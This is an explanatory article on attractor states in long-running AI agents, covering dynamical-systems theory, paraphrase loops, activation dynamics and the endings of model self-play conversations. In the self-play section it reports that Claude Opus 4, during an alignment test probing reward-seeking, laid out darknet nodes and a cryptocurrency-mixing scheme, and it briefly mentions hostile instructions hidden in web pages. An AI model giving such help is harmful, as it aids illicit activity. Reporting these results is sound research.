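# Attractor States and Behavioral Transitions in Long-Running AI Agents

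## What attractors, basins and transitions mean for an agent that runs in a loop

In research on AI agents, an attractor state is a pattern of behavior that an agent falls into and keeps returning to, such as repeating a phrase, retrying a command that has already failed, or steering every conversation back to one subject. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies systems whose current state and a rule determine what happens next, such as pendulums, fish populations and climates. An agent also fits this description, with some reservations. It is a language model that acts over many steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the results before it acts again.

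An agent left running for a long time reads mostly its own earlier output, so a habit that appears early can reinforce itself. Mathematics has precise terms for how such a process can develop. Some of these terms apply to agents almost exactly and others only by analogy, so this section starts with their mathematical definitions.

### The loop and its state

At each step, the software around the model assembles a text from the instructions, the task, and some record of what has happened so far. The model reads this text, called its context, and writes a continuation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If the continuation contains a command, the software runs it. The software then adds the output and any result to the text for the next step. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed for the whole run. So if the agent behaves differently at step 10,000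 than at step 10, the cause lies in the text, the stored files, the outside world or chance.

In symbols:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t), ε(t))

Here s(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is input from outside (a user's message, a web page that has changed) and ε(t) is randomness. Most of the randomness comes from sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. The rule F includes both the model and the software. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) uses nearly the same equation, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) adds a second equation, with its own noise, for what an observer sees.

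The state s has to hold everything that determines the next step. That includes more than the visible text, since two agents with identical text but different files on disk will get different results from the same command. For a coding agent, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) lists tool logs, patches, summaries, pinned requirements and recent files as parts of the state. Kaplanski also splits F into the model and an update rule that determines what carries over to the next step. An agent that appends each output to a transcript therefore has a different F from one that replaces its old text with the newest output, even when they share one model, and the two agents can have different attractors.

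The agent's surroundings belong in the state because its own account of them can be wrong. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, reconstructed the situation that an agent's log implied at each step and compared it with the true one. They measured the gap, which can be at most 1, by subtracting the accuracy of the implied situation from the validity of the current action. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the gap reached 0.857 at intermediate conclusions, which means the agent's actions still looked sensible even though it had misread the situation.

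### One equation with two resting places

A real agent's state is far too large to draw. A single number shows most of the relevant behavior:

x(t+1) = tanh(1.5x(t) + h)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and h is a parameter that someone can adjust from outside. The equation does not describe any actual agent, but as an illustration, we can use negative x to represent ordinary work, positive x to represent a fixation, and h to represent the pressure toward that fixation.

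If h is 0 and x starts at 0.1, the next values are roughly 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44, 0.58 and 0.70, and the sequence levels off near 0.86, where tanh(1.5x) equals x. A state that the rule maps to itself is a fixed point. This equation has three, at about +0.86, −0.86 and exactly 0. Near ±0.86, each step shrinks a small displacement to 39% of its size, so x returns after a nudge. Near 0, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.5, so x moves away. In general, a state returns to a fixed point after a nudge if the rule shrinks small displacements in every direction. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) sets out this test for language models.

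The two stable points are attractors. All negative starting values end at −0.86 and all positive ones at +0.86. These two sets of starting values are the basins of attraction, and the unstable point at 0 is the border between them.

An attractor can also be a cycle of states. With −1.5 in place of 1.5, x ends up alternating indefinitely between +0.86 and −0.86, a cycle of period two, and returns to that cycle after a small push. The behavioral counterpart would be an agent that repeatedly makes and reverts the same edit to a file.

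Now turn the dial up from 0. The lower resting point and the border move toward each other:

| h | Lower stable point | Border of its basin | Push needed to leave | Displacement left after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.86 | 0 | 0.86 | 39% |
| 0.15 | −0.75 | −0.32 | 0.43 | 65% |
| 0.20 | −0.65 | −0.50 | 0.15 | 87% |
| 0.21 | none | none | – | – |

At h ≈ 0.2075 the two points meet and vanish, an event that mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation. Only the upper state remains, at about 0.92, and x has to go there. A change of 0.01 in the dial has moved x by about one and a half units. (The last column is why researchers treat slow recovery from small disturbances as a possible warning sign.)

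Turning the dial back to 0.20, or even to 0, leaves x in the upper state, because that state still exists at those settings and x is in its basin. x drops back only when h falls below about −0.21 and the upper state vanishes. Because of this effect, called hysteresis, you need to know the history as well as the current setting to tell where x is when h is between −0.21 and 0.21. One hypothesis is that something similar happens in agents. A broken tool may start a fixation, and repairing the tool may not end it, because by then the context is full of the agent's own text about the broken tool.

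The jump can also be slow. At h = 0.3, a run that starts at −0.86 crosses zero on the ninth step. At h = 0.21, a run from the same start takes roughly eighty steps to cross zero. It spends most of them moving slowly past the place where the fixed point used to be, which the mathematical literature calls a ghost, so someone who watched for only fifty steps would report that x was stable.

That example is close to a metastable state, which Farid defines as one that holds a process for a very long time without being an attractor. Randomness also produces metastable states. If x gets a random kick at every step, and a kick is occasionally large enough to push it across the border, neither resting place is permanent. The process stays near one for a long time, then moves to the other and stays near it. Song and Cai looked for long-lived wrong beliefs of this kind in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation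 of household tasks, and found that agents with mistaken beliefs about the room were not strongly trapped in them.

### Routes from one pattern to another

Climate scientists ask the same question about how the Earth might switch from one regime to another. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) proposed three mechanisms for such transitions, and the 2025 review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* still uses that classification.

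The dial example is the route they call bifurcation-induced, in which conditions change until the current state disappears. In an agent, the slowly changing quantity could be the share of the context that old error messages occupy, or the difficulty of the task. In a controlled 64-step puzzle, Song and Cai found that collapse rose sharply as they injected more stress. The level of injected stress predicted collapse almost perfectly (0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but stress that arose naturally was only a modest predictor. The sharp rise fits a disappearing state, but it would also fit any steep, smooth response. Lowering the stress again and looking for hysteresis would help distinguish the two.

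Chance alone can also move the process across the basin boundary while conditions stay the same. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), this noise-induced tipping becomes more likely as the system nears a saddle-node bifurcation. The reason is that a smaller kick can then move x out of its basin. In the table, the kick has to exceed 0.86 at h = 0, but just over 0.15 is enough at h = 0.20.

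For one kind of agent behavior, a language model stuck repeating a phrase, this route is more than an analogy. Farid shows that the chance of escape in one pass through the phrase follows the law that governs a particle shaken out of a well. At low temperature, the chance falls exponentially with the gap between the model's score for the repeated token and its score for the closest rival, divided by the temperature. Under plain sampling, every token keeps some probability, so escape is always possible and the loop is metastable. But many deployed systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen p. Once each token in the loop reaches p by itself, the sampler can draw no other token, and the metastable loop becomes a permanent trap.

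Ashwin and colleagues focused mostly on a less familiar route, in which the stable state remains stable but moves too fast for the system to keep up. The toy equation shows this if we replace x with its distance from a center c and let c fall by a fixed amount each step. If c falls by 0.1 per step, x follows its resting place at a lag of about 0.2. If c falls by more than about 0.14 per step, x drops so far behind that it crosses the border and ends up in the upper state. The lower state still exists at every moment, and its basin stays the same width. In their simple climate model, the critical rate was about 0.185 per year: at 0.18 the temperature returned to its moving equilibrium, and at 0.19 it ran away.

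The equivalent for an agent would be a project whose requirements change faster than the agent rewrites its notes, so that it works from a plan based on requirements that no longer apply. Showing that this is more than an analogy would require an experiment that varies only the speed of the change.

Later work added sudden shocks from outside. The clearest demonstration is a physical experiment. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (Sreelatha, Radhakrishnan and Sujith, 2026) describes a one-meter air duct with an electrically heated grid inside. The duct begins to roar when heat and sound reinforce each other. When the voltage rose slowly, the roar started at about 2.26 volts, and when it fell slowly, the roar stopped at about 2.08, a difference called hysteresis. Between those values silence and roar are both stable, and which one occurs can depend on how the voltage got there.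 After a slow climb to 2.16 volts, the duct stayed silent in all ten trials. After a jump from 0.50 to 2.16 volts within 0.3 milliseconds, it roared in all ten.

Sreelatha and colleagues treat a shock as the limiting case of a change too fast for the system to follow. For an agent, a shock could be a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, or a summary that removes most of the working notes in one step. A shock can also be too brief to cause a transition. In the toy equation, if h is raised to 0.3 for eight steps and then returned to 0, x goes back to −0.86, but if the pulse lasts nine steps, x moves to +0.86 and stays there.

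The routes combine, as Ashwin and colleagues point out, and a single recorded run will rarely show which one caused a transition. They call for different remedies. Slowing down the change helps if the agent could not keep up with it, but does little against bad luck in sampling. With an agent, unlike a climate, researchers can save the state just before the transition and restart from it many times. If only some of the copies make the transition under identical inputs, chance played a part.

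### Why the length of a run matters

Suppose an agent has a 0.2% chance of entering a loop at each step, independent of earlier steps. The chance that it has entered one by step H is then 1 − (1 − 0.002)^H, which is 9.5% by step 50, 50% by about step 346, and 86% by step 1,000. The increase comes only from the length of the run, since the agent itself doesn't change. If it were tested only on 50-step runs, about nine in ten would show no loop.

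Song and Cai use this formula as a baseline to see how far real agents depart from it. In their tests on a simulated retail help desk, errors clustered more than independent errors would. Two things can make the formula badly wrong over a long run.

Runs may differ in their risk of entering a loop. Suppose half of all runs carry a 0.4% risk per step and the other half carry none. By step 50, about 9% of runs have entered a loop, compared with 9.5% if every run carried a 0.2% risk per step. Detecting that difference would take thousands of runs. By step 1,000, the figures are 49% and 86%. A short test therefore cannot be extrapolated to a long deployment unless one knows whether the risk is spread evenly across runs.

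The other is that agents may get out again. If an agent in a loop has a 1% chance per step of leaving it, 86% of runs will still have been in a loop at some point by step 1,000, but only about 17% will be in one at that step. A report of how often agents loop ought to state whether it counts the runs that have ever entered a loop or the runs that are in one at a given step.

Whether an agent counts as stuck also depends on the length of the run. Farid computed the temperature at which a repetition loop in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has an even chance of surviving. The median was 0.67 for one further pass through the loop and 0.40 for 1,024 passes. At a temperature of 0.5, a typical loop therefore looks locked in a short run but is escapable in a long one.

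### Why researchers write "attractor-like"

A strict attractor is defined by what happens as time goes to infinity, but agent runs are finite. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) explicitly assumes that convergence means convergence within the steps observed. Under that assumption, a run can count as converged while it is only lingering in a state it would eventually leave, such as the eighty-step ghost or any metastable state that outlasts the experiment.

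Sampling is also random, which makes it harder to test whether a process returns after a disturbance. In the version of Kaplanski's 30-step loops with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini that keeps a growing transcript, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of outcomes about 35% of the time, a rate Kaplanski calls the stochastic floor. Until experimenters know this floor, they learn very little from seeing one disturbed run end somewhere new.

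Almost nobody observes an agent's full state. Researchers usually convert each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and look for clusters. The number of clusters they find depends on the radius they allow. One of Tacheny's 50-step rewriting runs contained five, two or one, depending on that choice. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* states that outsiders have access to neither the true state space of a deployed system nor the rule that moves the system through it.

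Even a phrase that repeats forever is not a fixed point of the whole state, because a context with 400 copies of it differs from one with 399. Farid therefore restricts statements about loops and attractors to the most recent tokens. An agent that keeps only the latest text could return to the same visible text, though its files and surroundings may have changed.

The evidence for applying these terms to language models varies, and Farid grades each correspondence between the mathematics and the models as proved, measured or conjectured. The correspondence between repetition loops in generated text and cycles is measured. It is still a conjecture that some prompts lie in the basin of a loop and others outside it, and that a long coherent stretch before drift is a metastable state. "Attractor-like" is the accurate term for a pattern that many runs settle into and tend to resume after a disturbance.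 Experimenters can establish such a pattern by running many copies, disturbing some, leaving the others alone, and counting how many in each group end up in it.

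## What happens when a model repeatedly rewrites its own text

The simplest loop has one prompt and one piece of text. The software puts the text into the prompt, the model writes a new version, and the new version replaces the old one:

a(t+1) = LLM(P(a(t)))

In a rewriting loop, a is the text and P is the surrounding prompt, such as an instruction to paraphrase. The loop has no transcript, files or tools, so the current text is the whole state, and researchers can inspect it directly. This makes rewriting loops a good place to check whether the concept of attractors describes real behavior.

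### Measuring how far a text moves

Tacheny built a procedure for this, which first uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector of length 1. The usual measure of similarity between two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Raw cosines are misleading because embedding models place their vectors in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences score high.

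Tacheny corrects the cosine scale using pairs of sentences whose similarity people have rated. Isotonic regression fits a curve from the cosine to the human rating, requiring only that the curve never goes down. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains that this is enough because embedding models put pairs in the right order but get the values wrong, so one can correct the score without changing the vectors.

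Tacheny then measures how the text moves. Each text's similarity to the previous one shows how big that step is, and its similarity to the first shows how far the run has moved from its start. Dispersion measures how spread out a stretch of the run is. To compute it, Tacheny averages the stretch's vectors, rescales the average to length 1, and takes 1 minus the similarity between this center and the text farthest from it.

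A stretch of texts counts as a cluster if each text has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before it and the dispersion stays below a chosen limit (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3). Up to two texts in a row may break these rules and count as outliers, but a third in a row ends the cluster.

These clusters define three regimes. A loop is contractive if, from some step on, it stays in a single cluster. It is oscillatory if it keeps moving among a finite set of clusters, and exploratory if it never settles. Tacheny calls the center of a cluster an attractor, which is looser than the mathematical use of the word.

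### Two prompts on one model

Tacheny tried two prompts on deepseek-r1:8b, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.8. Both runs lasted 50 steps and began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations."

In one run, the prompt was to make the sentence slightly more natural and fluent without changing its meaning. Consecutive texts had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original leveled off near 0.75. With the dispersion limit at 0.2, steps 0 to 18 formed one cluster and steps 21 to 50 formed a slightly tighter one. Tacheny classes this run as contractive, but the wording kept changing. By step 50 the sentence had grown from 11 words to 27, and its reference to generations had become a reference to time zones.

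The other prompt asked the model to summarize the text and then negate its main idea abstractly. Similarity between consecutive versions mostly ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and similarity to the original text stayed mostly below 0.2. No clusters appeared at any setting. Tacheny classifies this run as exploratory and reports no oscillation under either prompt.

The printed texts don't fully support that. From step 20 to step 50 of the negation run, every even-numbered sentence describes reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one describes it as fixed, objective or ordered. Tacheny's appendix mentions "continuous oscillation between opposing philosophical positions". The clustering rule misses this because it requires neighboring texts to be alike, and in a two-step cycle between opposites they never are. It could detect an oscillation only if the texts stayed at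 each position for several steps.

The paraphrase run shows a milder alternation. From step 3 to step 13, music bridges cultural divides in the odd-numbered sentences and transcends cultural boundaries in the even-numbered ones. Then the pattern breaks up. These changes barely affect the embedding, since the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

### Cycles of period two

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had already measured this kind of alternation on a much larger scale in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs, plus 400 Chinese sentences, for 15 rounds each. Eight models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrased the English sentences. In each round, the model generated ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6, and the most probable one became the input for the next round.

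Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier. Edit distance here is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text.

One of their examples, from GPT-4o-mini, concerns the filibuster in the US Senate. By round 7 the sentence had settled into a frame in which five words kept changing:

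| Round | In this … | the filibuster … | as a … | to … | 51 senators from … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | way | serves | safeguard | prevent | dominating |
| 8 | manner | acts | protection | stop | overpowering |
| 9 | way | serves | safeguard | prevent | dominating |

Round 8 also added "simple" before "majority", and round 9 kept it. Rounds 7 and 8 are six word edits apart in a 21-word sentence, a distance of 0.29. Rounds 8 and 9 are five edits apart (0.24). Rounds 7 and 9 differ only by "simple", so their distance is 0.05 and they contribute 0.95 to the score.

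A perfect two-cycle scores 1, but so does a text that never changes, so Wang and colleagues also plotted the distance between every pair of rounds. The plots show a checkerboard pattern in which even rounds resemble each other, as do odd rounds, while consecutive rounds differ more. On the English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and GPT-4o 0.81, while Llama 3 70B showed a weaker cycle at 0.60.

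The cycle was hard to break. Wang and colleagues raised the temperature for GPT-4o-mini in steps to 1.5, which made the texts differ more, but they still alternated. Higher temperatures produced nonsense. The alternation also persisted when they picked one of four prompts at random in each round or switched among four different models. A longer prompt that demanded varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67, but texts two rounds apart still differed by only 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. Randomly swapping words in 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62, while replacing the same share with synonyms lowered it only to 0.73.

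The experimenters always kept the most probable of ten candidates, which favors the model's preferred wordings and probably made the cycles tighter than they would be in ordinary use. When they chose among the candidates at random instead, periodicity fell. Tacheny's loop drew just one sample per step, which may be why its alternation between divides and boundaries stopped after eleven steps.

Why two? Wang and colleagues point out that paraphrasing is invertible: if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B. An instruction to paraphrase also discourages the model from returning the text unchanged, so the shortest loop left is A, B, A. They tested a variant in which the model also saw the previous version and had to differ from both. The period became three, as this account predicts. (They found scores of 0.65 to 0.87 on other tasks too, including translation into Chinese and back.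 In translation the instruction itself alternates, so a period of two is built in, and the score mainly shows how well a text survives the round trip.)

### How much the prompt decides

If forbidding a model to leave its text unchanged produces the cycle, a prompt that allows it to do so should produce a fixed point. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, where they asked GPT-5.5 to revise each of 50 machine learning conference abstracts ten times. Their prompt told the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid needless paraphrase. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a step that changed nothing, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default temperature, 94% did. No abstract oscillated persistently.

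Many abstracts that came back unchanged from one revision changed again in a later one. At the default temperature, the last revision left only 56% of the abstracts unchanged, so at least 38% had stopped changing and then started again. Even at temperature 0, the last revision altered 8% of them. A fully deterministic loop would never change a text that it had once returned unchanged, so some randomness must have remained. The abstracts also started close to their final form. At temperature 0, the first revision had an average edit distance of only 0.06. A rough draft or a piece of fiction might change more.

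The studies by Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used different models, texts and prompts, so the comparison between them is only suggestive. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) gives cleaner evidence. For 300 steps, the researchers had models alter a small program that steers a character around a grid, and they accepted every valid change. Because programs are exact strings, they could count repeats without an embedding or a threshold.

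Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, tested with 50 wordings of the instruction, soon began repeating program structures in most runs. In 87% of runs, it produced fewer than 20 different structures in 300 steps, while a conventional algorithm that makes random changes produced about 143. One run alternated between the same two programs for most of its length.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The model wrote an average of 269 different programs per run when asked for "exploratory modifications", but only 44 when asked for a program that had been "slightly restructured". Each average covers 30 runs, and runs under the same prompt varied little, so this is much stronger support for the effect of the prompt than Tacheny's two runs. The effect is also hard to predict, since instructions that sound almost the same sometimes led to very different results.

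Tacheny goes further and concludes that the transformation, not the model, controls the regime. The program experiments are evidence against that. Gurkan and colleagues gave four of the prompts to seven models, and the models ranked in much the same order on each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301. Each model ran only once on each prompt, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

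### What the measurements can establish

An embedding discards most of a text's wording, so a paraphrase loop can be contractive in embedding space while its wording repeats in a cycle. Whether the loop has converged therefore depends on which property is supposed to stop changing.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracks the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of a text as each model in a chain passes it to the next. Gurkan and colleagues summarize the method as comparing a property's value at the start of each chain with its value at the end. The attractor is strong if chains that start far apart all end near the same value, and absent if each chain ends about where it began. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length.

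Calibration corrects only the scale of an embedding, so it cannot recover a change in meaning that barely affects the cosine. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), which examines how embedding models compare expressions of measurement, points out that the cosine gives every dimension of the vector the same weight. This could matter a great deal for an agent, since a run may look static even when one figure in a budget changes at every step.

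Tacheny argues that raw cosines would give the same regimes, because calibration preserves the order of similarities. This holds only if researchers convert the thresholds along with the scores. A cutoff of 0.8 on the calibrated human scale corresponds to a different raw cosine, so a researcher who applies 0.8 to raw cosines will find different clusters.

The larger gap is in the evidence about basins, the sets of starting texts that lead to the same attractor. Tacheny used a single starting sentence and reports one run for each prompt, so those runs can't show how far a basin extends. Wang and colleagues used more than a thousand starting texts, but each entered its own cycle, consistent with its meaning. This looks more like a very large number of attractors with small basins than one attractor with a wide basin. Their random edits are the closest these studies come to testing whether a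 loop returns to its attractor after a disturbance.

### Attractors and chaos inside the network

Other researchers look for attractors in a model's activations, the numbers it computes to get from the input text to the next token. The model computes these numbers layer by layer, and some researchers treat the changes from one layer to the next as a trajectory.

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that questions about one fictional world have similar activations at a certain layer, even if they share almost no words. In Llama 3.1 8B, a question about Gandalf and one about Mount Doom had nearly the same activations at layer 24. Chytas and Singh hypothesize that the layers act like a contracting map applied repeatedly, with a separate attractor for each concept. They estimate each attractor by averaging activations. However, each layer has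 its own weights, so the model does not apply one rule repeatedly. Layers that only sorted inputs by topic would produce the same clustering.

A better test is to displace the activations and see whether they return. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that activations displaced in the middle layers tended to move back toward their usual path, while those displaced at the second-to-last layer often stayed far from it. According to *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a vector added to the activations also fades over later layers. These experiments show a return after a disturbance, but only over the few dozen layers that produce one token.

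The mathematics of attractors applies literally to looped models, which send their activations through the same block of layers many times before producing a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo, et al., 2026) followed four of these models through 128 passes. In three, each layer in the block settled to its own fixed point, so the activations traced the same closed path on every pass. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. The difference seems to depend partly on whether the block receives the original input again on each pass. In untrained test networks, every design was unstable without this repeated input.

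Other researchers report chaos, in which two almost identical starting states separate exponentially fast while both stay within bounds. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that encode a prompt and had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer without random sampling. In about 90% of cases, the two answers began with identical tokens, and the difference between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged.

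This is strong sensitivity, but unlike in textbook chaos, the separation grew in jumps. Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust overall value for the Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate that normally defines chaos. The changes they made were also about as small as the rounding errors of the 16-bit arithmetic that the model ran on. If rounding alone can change which token the model picks, that might explain why some of the GPT-5.5 abstracts kept changing at temperature 0.

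The paper's most useful experiment for understanding long runs limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With very small windows, the two answers diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, they never diverged, because the altered part of the prompt left the window before it changed any tokens, and both copies then had the same input. With large windows, the difference stayed in the window and eventually affected the output.

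Results about activations carry over only partly to rewriting loops, because the model computes its activations afresh from the text at every step. A disturbance inside the network can affect the next step only if it changes what the model writes. Convergence across layers is therefore not enough to hold an agent in a pattern. A pattern can also form despite divergence between tokens. For example, two paraphrase runs can first differ at the third word and still both end up saying that music brings people together.

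## Where conversations between AI models end up

A conversation between two copies of the same model, which researchers call self-play, is another loop in which a model reads mostly its own output. Unlike a rewriting loop, it keeps a growing transcript, and no instruction says how each step should change the text. If the opening prompt also leaves the subject open, the conversation's direction depends almost entirely on the model's own tendencies.

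### The "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4

The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on abilities and safety that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them only a loose instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and became more and more spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most of the conversations had reached themes like cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or turns that contained only blank space.

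Anthropic counted the words and emoji in 200 of these 30-turn conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them. Emoji were much less evenly spread. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses, and about five-sixths of the conversations did not use it.

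The 90–100% figure covers only the turn to the topic of consciousness at the start. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies it to the whole progression, which would mean that more than nine in ten conversations ended in symbols and silence. Anthropic wrote only "most" for the later phases, and even the most widespread emoji appeared in 65.5% of the conversations.

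The full bliss state also depended on a set-up that kept requesting replies after the models would have stopped. When Anthropic let them end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual phase.

Claude Opus 4 also entered the bliss state during some of Anthropic's automated alignment tests, which gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of the tests. In one, an auditor tried to elicit dangerous reward-seeking behavior. The model began by laying out darknet nodes and a scheme for mixing cryptocurrency. Later it declared that the system it was working on had fulfilled its purpose, and by the end it was writing short lines in the style of Zen verse, including "The gateless gate stands open."

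Anthropic published no direct figure for how often the bliss state occurred in conversations with people, but another part of the same card gives a rough idea. Anthropic screened 250,000 transcripts from early testing with real users for signs of extreme happiness in the model and found 1,787. It assigned 3.87% of those, or about 70 conversations, to a cluster of exuberant exchanges about consciousness. That is about 0.03% of the transcripts screened, far below the 13% figure. The comparison can only suggest an order of magnitude, because the screen looked for happiness rather than the bliss state and covered an intermediate version of the model.

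### How the ending changed in later Claude models

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had observed no other state comparable to this one, but a year later it had observed several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners, describes 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns with each of a series of Claude models. Researchers started each conversation with some variant of "You may act freely in this open-ended context" and recorded its main subject and how it ended.

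The bliss ending, defined here as long runs of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, occurred in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1. It did not occur in models from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended by sending single emoji back and forth (66% and 57% of conversations, respectively). Mythos Preview ended 55% of its conversations with coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation.

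With 200 conversations per model, the sampling error on each of these percentages is at most about 7 points, so the differences between generations are real. The 32% isn't comparable to the 90–100% from 2025, because the two figures come from different models and phases.

The subjects also changed. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 most often discussed how performative the exchange was (46%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed the conversation itself (50%). Half of the Mythos Preview conversations centered on uncertainty. Mythos Preview typically opened by asking the other copy for an unrehearsed answer about what its experience was like.

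These changes don't follow a steady trend. Opus 4.1 used 1,306 emoji per conversation on average, Opus 4.5 used 0.2, and Opus 4.6 ended more than half of its conversations in emoji. A new version of a model can evidently end conversations quite differently from how the previous version typically did, so a finding about one version is weak evidence about the next.

In one Mythos Preview transcript with a circular ending, the two copies discussed uncertainty, wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One sent a handshake emoji and promised to let any further symbol be the last word. The other thanked it and also promised to stop. The next message was a turtle emoji, and the goodbyes continued. The software required 30 turns whatever the models wrote, which partly explains this ending. But Mythos Preview shows the same habit with human users, tending to wind down conversations earlier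 than they expect.

Anthropic says that the endings reveal distinct "personalities", but that it is unclear when to use that word rather than call them trained habits of style. Across models, it found that conversations lacked direction when nobody had set a goal. Some pairs began by inventing a small task for themselves, but that structure faded within a few turns.

Later system cards do not show whether newer models end self-play conversations the way Mythos Preview did. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists no section on self-play, and neither does the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

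### Endings in models from other companies

An informal survey in February 2026 covered self-play in a much wider range of models. Two copies of each model talked for 30 turns under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", once for each of five opening prompts, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" For most of the leading models, the conversations ended in a way that was particular to that model and roughly consistent across the five prompts.

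Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in conversation designed things, writing protocols, checklists and numbered versions of the same document. Each copy kept asking the other for details that neither had. When the opening prompt asked for a conversation about climbing, they started with climbing styles and skill levels, then discussed why gyms grade routes differently. Next they drafted a line to defuse an argument about grades, and they ended by sending each other the same words, "Grades are local."

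xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into invented cosmic vocabulary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 discussed self-awareness for a while, agreed that the conversation had reached its natural end, and exchanged empty messages. Then one copy broke the silence to remark that the silence was itself a loop. Other models produced mock notices of a system shutting down, or single punctuation marks.

Having one copy of Grok play a human user did little to keep the conversation ordinary. The "user" began as a bored office worker with a question about spreadsheets, but several turns later both copies were writing in all capitals about fantasy football and video-game bosses.

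#### The same model at successive stages of training

The survey also covered OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can use these to see at which stage an ending appears.

After initial training on large amounts of text, OLMo learns to imitate example answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Early in this stage, one 32-billion-parameter version repeated lists of what an assistant is for, followed by ever longer chains of postscripts. By step 6,000, every run had locked into an exact loop. Some copies repeated the same paragraph to each other, while others alternated between two polite stock phrases, a period-two cycle like those Wang and colleagues found in paraphrasing.

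The next stage trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. After this stage, more varied conversations replaced the exact loops, including programming tutorials and a fantasy story with an advancing plot. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results. Its early checkpoints produced some of the richest conversations in the survey, about physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid, but by step 2,300, four out of five runs ended in quiet affirmations of presence with leaf emoji.

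This sequence suggests that one training stage can create an ending and a later one can remove it. But each checkpoint had only about five runs, and a result of four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between roughly 28% and 99%. Conversations between the finished OLMo models also covered such varied subjects that the survey assigned them no characteristic ending.

#### A prompt that forbade the habit

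The survey tested whether instructions could prevent an ending by giving GPT-5.2 a system prompt with nine prohibitions and an instruction to converse naturally. The prohibitions covered designing protocols or frameworks, numbering versions, writing code, building decision trees and several related things.

The conversation began well, with reflections on why busy days can feel empty and alike. By turn 22, it was effectively a decision tree, with one copy asking the other to pick two words from fixed lists so that it could suggest a single ten-minute action. The final turn was a set of rules for writing a rough paragraph, including banned words and instructions on when to stop.

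When the same prohibitions came with a request to talk about climbing, all three runs stayed on climbing. The late turns still traced how one slip of the foot leads to the next, as thoroughly as GPT-5.2 otherwise discussed protocols, so the subject was evidently easier to change than the style.

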